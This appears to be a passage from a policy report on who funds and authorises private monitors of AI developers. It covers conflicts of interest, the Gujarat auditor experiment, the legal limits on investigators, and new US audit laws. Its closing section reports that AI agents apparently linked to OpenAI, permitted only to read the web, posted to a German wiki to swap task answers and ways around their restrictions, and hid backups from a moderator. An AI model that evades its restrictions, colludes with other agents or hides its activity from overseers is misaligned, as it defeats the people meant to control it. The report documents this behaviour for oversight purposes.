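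Current systems are probably not reliable enough for questions on which a treaty or a large fine depends. Monitors and developers could start with less important questions and have people check the answers. Bodies that already have a right to the data, such as the European Commission, could adopt the method soonest. Outsiders without that right would still need the company's agreement.

Intelligence agencies may gain the most from AI tools that search large sets of records, because they collect far more than their staff could read. Developers will also benefit, since a tool that can find a rogue agent in a billion records can also find an employee who spoke to a journalist. If developers adopt these tools faster than monitors do, private bodies could end up with better software but fewer human sources.

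## Who pays, and what the payer gets

Payers can usually influence a monitor's findings without asking for a false report. They can fund some questions and not others, choose people likely to agree with them, or let a contract lapse. How much this matters depends on what the payer could lose from an honest finding and how easily the monitor could manage without the money.

### Five sources of money

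Philanthropy pays for most of METR's and Epoch AI's work. Donors seldom see findings before everyone else does, but they decide which subjects get studied. A foundation that fears people will lose control of AI will probably fund tests of rogue agents before it funds research on faulty software in welfare systems. The monitoring organisation also knows what its donors hope to learn and when their grants end.

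A company can instead pay its own assessor, as listed companies pay their auditors. Anthropic is paying Accenture on this basis. This arrangement puts pressure on the assessor even if the company makes no threats, because the assessor knows the company will decide on the next contract.

Some monitors sell data or advice. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Epoch has advised the investment firm Bridgewater and researched AI trends for Sequoia Capital Global Equities. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and spends the profits mainly on its free research. But investors pay most for information that nobody else has, so a monitor that depended on their fees would have a reason to publish late or not at all. Epoch prefers work it can publish, but makes exceptions, such as for sensitive advice to governments. Its clients have also included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and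 Anthropic, which own or use some of the data centres it measures.

Governments pay for some private monitoring too. Britain's AI Security Institute is a donor to METR, which also earns a small part of its income by helping the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. A government can steer the monitoring it funds towards foreign companies and away from its own projects, and it can stop paying after an election.

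With a pooled fund, no company would pay its own assessor directly. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. The companies could still weaken the fund by keeping their contributions low, seeking seats on its board or leaving.

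A compulsory levy would stop payers from leaving, but only if they couldn't choose who collected it. Some American bank supervisors depend on fees from the banks they oversee, and lenders have sometimes been able to choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the office.

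### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

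They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to new rules. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee
- a separate team went back and repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

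Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the share at 59 per cent, which implies that auditors wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The difference also held among auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time, so the new rules changed how the same people behaved rather than merely replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

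The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants, mainly because the worst polluters improved.

### Applying the result to AI

The experiment is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own assessor. It is weaker evidence that a pooled fund would work by itself, because the researchers changed several things at once. If most of the effect came from the repeat measurements, a fund without them might achieve little.

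Some AI findings could be rechecked in much the same way. If an assessor reports that a company's monitoring catches 95 per cent of simulated attacks, a second team can rerun a sample of them. A conclusion that a model has no hidden intention to deceive its developer is harder to recheck, because two honest teams could read the same records and disagree. The second team would have to check the evidence behind the conclusion, including whether the assessor had left out transcripts that cast doubt on it.

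Rechecking a small random sample of findings is a good way to catch habitual dishonesty, but it can easily miss a single false finding. Suppose an assessor publishes ten findings and a second team rechecks two at random. The team has a 78 per cent chance of picking at least one false finding if five of the ten are false, but only a 20 per cent chance if one is. That one could be the finding that matters most, so the fund should also recheck every finding on which a release decision depends.

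Random assignment is harder to copy, because many firms can measure particulates but only a few organisations can investigate a frontier developer. Apollo Research and Goodfire have different skills, so a lottery between them would often pick the one less suited to the task. A fund could instead draw lots among the teams qualified for each task, or rotate them so that no team investigated the same company every year.

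Gujarat's plants also had to accept an auditor, and the state's regulator could punish them for what the auditor found. Most AI developers don't have to accept one, so a pooled fund would need them to agree in advance to accept any auditor it sent.

AI assessors are also probably less dishonest than the Gujarat auditors were. Those auditors were little-known firms whose reports few outsiders read, but METR would lose much of its value to everyone if it invented a result. Bias in AI assessments is more likely to appear in the choice of questions, the wording of a summary or a decision not to pursue something.

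### METR's money

METR has the strictest public rule on company money among the better-known evaluators. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and, in *Why donate?*, that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR's rule used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, its chief executive wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, with constraints that included excluding senior decision-makers and keeping such gifts below half of its funding. The auditing institute AVERI was still less strict in January 2026, when Fortune reported that it had accepted donations from current and former employees below executive level.

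Donors can evidently provide large sums without money from the AI companies. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to back large charitable projects, raised about $38 million for a programme on dangerous AI capabilities run by METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced roughly $71 million, more than four times METR's share of the 2024 money.

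METR names a fairly wide range of supporters, including people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew and Packard charities, Schmidt Sciences, and funds that pool money from many donors. The names alone do not show whether one supporter provides most of the money, which would give that supporter far more influence than the others.

Developers also give METR free use of their models, which METR describes as "significant". If a company withdrew this access, METR could use donors' money to pay for the company's released models. It could not buy access to unreleased ones, so it depends on developers' cooperation much more than on their money.

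### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose an evaluator with much closer commercial ties. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team inside Anthropic that attacks models to expose their flaws, assesses their alignment and tests their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. This figure does not show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture for its assessments.

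Accenture was already helping to sell Anthropic's products. Under a deal Anthropic announced in December 2025, the companies set up a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. They also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design AI products for its clients. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Dario Amodei called "our largest ever deployment".

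Accenture could lose more than an evaluation contract. If Faculty reported that Claude often sabotaged its users' work, for example, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to clients why they had recommended Claude. Nobody has shown that this risk has influenced a finding, but Faculty's staff will know about it without being told.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum terms: frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

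Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. Its payment may satisfy the last condition, since nobody has reported a fee that depends on the results. But the hope of a renewed contract could have much the same effect as such a fee.

Anthropic's announcement came out on the same day as the letter and was not a reply to it, but it did address the payment. Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency of this work" and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It had already taken that position in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic was starting an arrangement it did not consider the right one.

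Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use several evaluators with different sources of funding until a better system exists. METR funds its own work at Anthropic. Accenture can take on similar work at other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's fees but would not remove the conflict of interest created by selling Claude.

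Urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also chose the evaluator. Anthropic could have given the money to an independent trustee and let the trustee choose, without waiting for a government or rival companies. Its case for Accenture was that the firm understands how businesses use AI, but Accenture gained that knowledge through the same kind of work that creates its conflict of interest.

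Accountants have had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The open letter's condition on other business would apply much the same rule to AI evaluators.

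### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An undisclosed payer can do a lot of damage even if the findings are sound, as the dispute over FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI introduced this set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024 to measure what AI models can do. OpenAI had paid for the work, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that.

Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Critics worried that the company could have used them to improve its score. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check this. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors, and said its contract had prevented it from revealing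 the partnership until around the time of o3's launch.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch published a result unfavourable to its client, which is some evidence that the payment had not bought a favourable one.

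Epoch AI now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and publicly lists OpenAI's role in developing FrontierMath. When it considers a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI to compare a model's performance on problems the company had and hadn't seen.

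Epoch continued to work with OpenAI. Its list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program to check answers to open mathematical problems. Epoch may be right that involving developers leads to better tests. However, the reform depends on Epoch telling people about a client before they contribute work or rely on a score, rather than waiting until the day the client announces a success.

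### Donors have interests too

Defenders of company money can reply that philanthropists are partial too. Of roughly $50 million in listed gifts to Epoch with stated amounts, about 96 per cent came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. That includes $2.74 million in March 2026 for Epoch's public data centre tracker and $22.7 million in October for general support. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Epoch, the money would be very hard to replace.

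Some donors' wealth also depends on the companies under assessment. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim but collected the main facts and replies. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026.

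At that valuation, the stake could be worth up to $7.7 billion. If a damaging safety report reduced Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the stake would lose up to $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit, though the foundation could still have an interest in how much it has to give away. Protos also quotes a commenter who noted that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

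Bass's claim is weakest on the link to METR. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, among its donors, although it says it has many donors it does not name. A connection through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR and supported Epoch, is better documented. The fund's main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. As worded, METR's published ban on gifts from employees of frontier companies does not cover gifts from the companies' investors.

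Beliefs that an organisation shares with its donors are harder to disclose than shareholdings. METR's statement of purpose includes the fear that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and many of its donors give because they share that fear. If METR concluded that the danger was small, some of them would probably give their money elsewhere. METR therefore has a reason to keep finding danger, but its need for access also gives it a reason to be lenient with a particular company. It could exaggerate the general risk in a report and still be too lenient with Anthropic.

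People in this field also know one another well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Monitors also recruit from one another. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research and Jean-Stanislas Denain from Epoch AI.

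These are good reasons to doubt that charitable money is neutral, but it is still less risky than a fee from the company under assessment. METR's donors cannot end its access to Anthropic or redact its report, and few of them would gain much from one lenient finding. METR could reduce the remaining doubt by publishing each large donor's share of its income and any significant stake that donor holds in a company METR assesses. It could also limit how much of its budget comes from any one source, as it once did for company employees as a group.

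Anthropic now has one evaluator that it pays, Accenture, and one that donors fund, METR, so it could test whether the source of money affects their conclusions. It could give both teams the same twelve questions and the same records, and have each write its conclusions before seeing the other's. Independent readers who didn't know which team had written which answer would then judge which was milder. If each team were equally likely to give the milder answer to any question, Accenture would do so on ten or more of the twelve only about 2 per cent of the time. A lopsided result could still come from differences in skill or outlook, so the readers would also have to check which team had missed something in the records.

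## What entitles a private body to watch, and who watches it

A charity that watches AI developers usually lacks the statute and minister's approval that an intelligence officer can point to, and nobody elected its staff. It may have the developer's consent or a public body's authorisation. If it has neither, it has to justify its monitoring by doing careful work that anyone can check.

### Consent, authorisation and open work

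Anthropic invited METR in, so it has little basis for objecting when METR reads its records. But consent binds only the party that gives it. Anthropic cannot consent for an engineer whose private messages appear in those records, and its invitation gives METR no right to monitor any other company. A monitor that relied on consent alone could not watch a company that refused, and that company might be the one most worth watching.

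Legislation is a stronger basis for monitoring than an invitation, because a legislature can give an assessor a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw, and voters can replace the legislators if they dislike the result. However, the legislature's authority ends at the border, and a government is unlikely to authorise anyone to look for its own secret project.

Epoch AI has no authorisation to monitor AI development and little need of it, because anyone may read permits or buy overhead photographs of buildings. It owes the people it writes about accuracy and a way to check its work. But good work cannot justify every method. Publishing accurate documents, for example, does not excuse breaking into an office to get them.

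| Monitor | Consent of those watched | Public authorisation | Careful, open work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tracking data centres | None | None | Strong: published methods and sources |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, while Anthropic allows it | None | Fairly strong, but readers cannot see the records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, on tighter terms | None | Weaker: no published results on internal-only models |
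| Private investigators with inside sources | None | None | Hard to check, because sources need protection |
| A multinational observatory | From member states, perhaps not from companies | Yes, if states create it | Depends on what members let it publish |
| European Commission's AI Office | Not needed | Yes, by statute | Limited: it has not named the companies it questioned |
| Intelligence agency | None | Yes, from one state | Mostly closed to the public |

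The more a monitor intrudes, the stronger the authority it needs. A monitor that counts cooling towers needs only to be accurate, but one that reads a company's internal messages needs the company's consent or, if the company refuses, a law that grants access.

### What the law allows

In 1969 two photographers took 16 aerial pictures of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas, for a client they would not name. The roof was unfinished, so the pictures could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court ruled that aerial photography could be an improper way to obtain a trade secret, even though the photographers had not trespassed or broken any aviation rule.

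That ruling is less threatening than it sounds to a monitor that tracks unfinished data centres, because the monitor buys images on the open market and publishes estimates of power rather than a manufacturing process that a competitor could copy. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also defines improper means fairly narrowly. The definition includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, but excludes lawful ways of acquiring information.

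The ban on persuading people to break secrecy matters most for work with insiders. The 2016 act protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law, but not those who give the same secret to a charity. A developer can also do something dangerous without breaking any law. A monitor should therefore send a worried employee to a lawyer before looking at any documents.

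Sharing secrets with foreign governments carries a further risk. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who knowingly receives stolen trade secrets, and knows that this will benefit a foreign government, can face up to 15 years in prison. An American charity would need very good legal advice before passing a stolen training record to a friendly foreign institute, as would an observatory that reports to all United Nations members.

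Computer misuse laws depend more on how someone gains access than on why. A researcher who copied what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal, and ran commands on a developer's server without permission, would commit a crime in most countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no general public interest defence. Collecting public web pages is much safer. In a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, an American appeals court held in 2022 that this probably does not count as unauthorised access. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of use, so a monitor that commits no crime can still lose a lawsuit.

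European data protection law covers information about identifiable people even when they posted it themselves. A data centre has no privacy rights, but a list of the engineers who seem to work on a secret project is personal data. The monitor needs a legal basis for keeping the list, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the engineers, and normally has to tell them it holds their data. Exceptions for journalism and research differ between countries.

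Defamation law limits what a monitor can publish. In the United States, a well-known developer or its chief executive would normally have to prove that the monitor knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, a company must show serious financial loss, and a publisher has a defence if it reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. Both countries' rules should protect careful work. The bigger danger is the expense of defending a case, since one long trial could cost a small group such as Sentinel more than its annual budget.

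| Method | Usual position in the United States and Europe |
|---|---|
| Reading permits, company filings, papers and job advertisements | Clearly lawful |
| Buying satellite images, or photographing an ordinary site from a public road | Clearly lawful |
| Asking former staff about matters that are not confidential | Clearly lawful |
| Collecting public web pages automatically | Usually no crime, but may break contracts, copyright or data protection law |
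| Publishing a leaked document that arrived unasked | Often protected in the United States if the subject is of public concern; less certain elsewhere |
| Keeping files on named employees | In Europe, only with a legal basis and safeguards |
| Taking a job at a developer under false pretences | Probably a breach of contract, with a serious risk of a trade secret claim |
| Paying or urging an employee to hand over secret files | Generally unlawful |
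| Using someone else's password, or a security flaw, to get in | A crime |

American courts have sometimes been lenient towards undercover reporting. Two ABC journalists used false references to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and filmed with hidden cameras. A jury awarded the chain more than $5 million, but in 1999 an appeals court cut the damages to $2. An AI developer could claim far more from an undercover employee who took its training methods.

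### Research in China

China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023. Besides state secrets, the law now covers other documents, data and materials that relate to "national security and interests", without defining those interests precisely. A public procurement notice for AI chips could become sensitive once a researcher combines it with fifty others.

Chinese authorities had already begun to act against firms that collect business information. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background checks on businesses, and detained five Chinese employees. That year, foreign subscribers also lost access to parts of several Chinese corporate and academic databases.

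An analyst in Washington who studies satellite images of Inner Mongolia runs little legal risk unless they travel to China, but a Chinese graduate student whom they pay to photograph the gate of a site there runs a great deal. A monitor should therefore do its work on China from abroad, avoid giving tasks to people inside the country, and check whether any detail it publishes could identify someone who helped. These precautions will cause it to miss things, and will make it harder to fill existing gaps in coverage, since Epoch AI already lists very few Chinese sites.

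### The Berkeley Protocol

A method can be lawful and still be careless or unfair. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020, sets a higher standard than lawfulness for investigations that use public online material. It is mainly for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. It is guidance, so nobody can enforce it against a monitor that has not adopted it.

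The protocol takes an investigator through six steps: searching, making a first assessment, collecting, preserving, verifying and analysing. A monitor of AI could adopt several of its rules almost unchanged:

- save each page with its address, the time and the name of the person who collected it
- compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the saved file
- keep the original and work on a copy
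- test more than one explanation of the evidence
- collect no more personal information than the question requires
- assess the risks to sources, bystanders and staff before starting

The preservation rules would have been useful in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's account of whether its model had accessed credentials changed within three weeks. Companies can also edit or delete web pages, but a monitor with dated, hashed copies can prove what a company published and when.

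Epoch AI once mistook condensers for cooling towers in satellite images. Testing other explanations would help analysts interpret such images, and writing down each alternative with the evidence for it makes a mistake easier for a colleague to catch.

The protocol is less helpful on two points. It is designed for gathering evidence of past events that could stand up in court, while a monitor often has to give a warning when it is only 60 per cent sure. It also deals with material that any member of the public can see, buy or ask for, so it gives little guidance to an assessor reading a company's private records. METR and Apollo Research would need a separate code for interview notes, confidential files and redactions.

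### Who checks the monitors

Suppose a charity wrongly reports that a company is hiding a data centre. The company can publish its permits, other researchers can recheck the images, and a court can award damages. If an intelligence agency makes the same mistake in a secret briefing, the company might lose a government contract and never learn why.

A government intelligence agency's overseers have much greater powers than a charity's donors and readers, who cannot demand to see its files. Ministers answer for the agency's work. Legislative committees can question its officers, read secret files and reduce its budget, and in the United States inspectors general investigate complaints from inside the agency.

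But these overseers depend heavily on what the agency shows them, and they can tell the public little of what they find. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed computers used by Senate staff investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. Oversight worked in the sense that the inspector general caught them, but the incident also showed how far an agency might go to keep track of its overseers.

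A private monitor answers to its board, which can dismiss the director, and to its donors, who have interests of their own. Readers can check Epoch AI's work well by repeating its calculations, but METR's evidence stays inside the companies, so only a second assessor with similar access could check METR's work properly. Corrections may also reach fewer people than the original mistake, as happened with the claim that China had 3,000 nuclear weapons.

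People harmed by a monitor's mistake have few good options. For example, an engineer whom a charity wrongly links to a secret project can hire a lawyer or post a reply. Monitors could cheaply improve on this by giving an outside reviewer access to their unpublished evidence and the power to require corrections. They could then publish how many complaints they receive each year and how many the reviewer upholds.

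### Laws that authorise private assessors

American lawmakers have begun to give private assessors the public authority that most of them lack. The measures differ in how much they require.

| Measure | Status | Must developers hire an assessor? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | Auditor registry due by 1 January 2029 |
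| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, still in committee in mid-September 2026 | Yes, above two levels of revenue and spending | Audits from one year after enactment |

SB 813 tells a California state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them charge the companies they assess at market rates, provided that no payment depends on the result. The law does not oblige any developer to use one, so designation gives an assessor official recognition but no right of access to developers.

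Its companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register before they offer or carry out certain AI audits from 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state will be able to remove auditors from the register. The wrongly accused engineer would then have somewhere to complain, at least if the auditor was registered. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to registration, a charity that tracks data centres from satellite images would not have to register.

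Illinois went further and became the first state to require outside audits of large developers. The state's House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the threshold for large developers as $500 million in revenue. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

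This right of access is a real improvement on access by invitation. Cooley (2026) compares it with the audits that the European Union requires of large online platforms. But the AI audit covers only compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers write these documents themselves, so a company that makes modest promises may pass more easily than one that makes ambitious ones.

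### What the federal bill would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

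The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the company to suspend the model. No embedded evaluator has powers like these today. A licensed verifier would have to send the government its results on internal-only models, including the kind that Transluce cannot publish.

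The public would see less, because the company would publish each report with redactions to protect trade secrets, security and some other interests. The government could review a redaction that seemed too broad, but its copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The bill would therefore replace much of the courts' oversight with the threat of losing a licence and with a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

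A private body would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because the bill treats protection against catastrophe as acceptable when they do. If a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, a verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent gets an expected loss of $100 billion and can accept the model, while one who puts it at 3 per cent gets $300 billion and has to object. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to settle the disagreement, and the company would choose which licensed verifier to hire.

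The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, its Republican lead sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill lapses if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. A new version seems quite possible, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and the bill's other lead sponsor, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat.

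### Could private checks displace public rules?

Critics fear, with good reason, that lawmakers will accept private audits as a substitute for regulation, since earlier drafts offered almost exactly that exchange. In June Obernolte and Trahan proposed combining twice-yearly private audits with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build AI. Nearly all unions and consumer groups rejected the proposal, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would still override state laws that impose new obligations on developers for frontier risk transparency, audits or incident reports, according to MLex (2026).

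California's bill began in a similar way. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A company could in effect have bought a legal defence from its assessor.

Critics are also suspicious of these measures because of who supports them. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California laws. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, as the source of the bill. Skilled assessors are also scarce, so those who join private verifiers are unavailable to a public inspectorate.

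Fathom replies that under the FRONTIER Act the government would set the standard, license competing verifiers and withdraw a licence when a verifier's work proved poor. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it argues that without such bodies the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Fathom is promoting its own idea, but its point about disclosure is largely right. The American government's testing centre still lacks a permanent head, so no public inspectorate is ready to do the work instead.

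Supporters can also point out that the final law omits the most objectionable part of SB 813. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as a response to federal inaction. The law takes no power away from regulators. Business groups object for the opposite reason. BSA, a software trade association, told MLex that California was creating a separate regime before national and international standards were ready.

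The critics' objections therefore apply to some clauses, but not to private assessment in general. Illinois requires audits without giving developers immunity or stopping other states from acting. A federal law could do the same and let verifiers add to public powers. If it instead overrides state rules and the promised verifiers turn out to be weak or few, the public could be less protected than before.

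### Closeness to the security services

Some investigators who present themselves as independent have close ties to the state. In *How Watchdogs are Silenced*, a report for the small American group Tech Inquiry, Poulson (2023) argues that friendships, board seats and money can turn critics of surveillance into partners in it.

Its clearest example is C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that combines company registers with location data to find people evading sanctions. The proposed network of open records on AI would use much the same method. About 89 per cent of C4ADS's revenue in 2021 came directly from the US federal government. C4ADS's director called it a "beta test-bed" for Palantir, a data company that works for the armed forces and immigration authorities.

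Poulson also criticises two better-known groups. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research centre that exposes spyware, had criticised facial recognition but used it with the FBI to identify people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Bellingcat searched for Russian spies with a facial recognition service that could find them in photographs posted by their wives, brothers and old friends. Advisers and employees of a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, were meanwhile campaigning for a new American intelligence agency modelled on Bellingcat.

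AI monitoring has comparable links. Schmidt co-wrote the essay that urged governments to gather intelligence on dangerous AI, and Schmidt Sciences is a donor to METR. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose interim director came from GCHQ, is another. These links don't show that anyone has altered a finding, but a monitor with them may scrutinise foreign laboratories more closely than its own government's, and Chinese officials could cite them as a reason to treat its researchers as spies.

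The groups gave Tech Inquiry partial answers. Citizen Lab's director, Ronald Deibert, called its use of facial recognition "one-off" but would not name the software. Aric Toler of Bellingcat said his group had turned down Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, partly because it offered its services to police and security agencies. He added that Russian journalists had used such tools before Bellingcat did, and that American agencies were already using them. That is a fair reply to the charge that Bellingcat showed the agencies what to do, but it does not address the complaint of a spy's sister whose birthday photographs ended up in an investigation.

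The pattern Poulson describes, in which watchdogs go easy on their own side, does not fit AI monitoring very well so far. Epoch AI's list began with only American sites, and METR has found flaws in American companies' safeguards. But both may have looked at American targets only because information about them is easiest to get, and neither organisation has had to report on a secret American military project.

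A monitor could reduce the suspicion by publishing all its government income, naming senior staff who came from intelligence agencies, and refusing secret assignments. However, some tests of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon require classified knowledge, and a monitor that refused all secret work would have to leave those tests to governments.

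## What happens after a warning

A private monitor can't order a company to stop, so it has to give its findings to someone who might act on them: the public, the developer or a government.

### Publish, warn the developer or tell a government

The argument for publishing got much stronger in September 2026, after the discovery that AI agents had been editing a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. Sydney Von Arx, of the AI safety group Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet in late August for agents acting outside their permitted environments when they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the site, DseWiki, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*, which relays a Reuters report.

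The agents were apparently allowed to read the internet but not to write to it. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) dates their first successful post to 24 May. From 16 June they used the wiki on a large scale to swap answers to their tasks, and they also shared ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backups with names starting "ZZZ", apparently so that the moderator would reach them last. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and many agents had names that referred to OpenAI.

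The researchers published on 4 September, 103 days after the first post. The agents had left the evidence on a website that anyone could read, so outsiders could find the incident from public traces, which nothing in the Medicare case had suggested was possible. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had already known about the incident for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, claims that the company knew before the Hugging Face attack and kept the wiki out of METR and Redwood Research's investigation. He bases the date partly on visits from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the activity stopped, which is suggestive but not proof.

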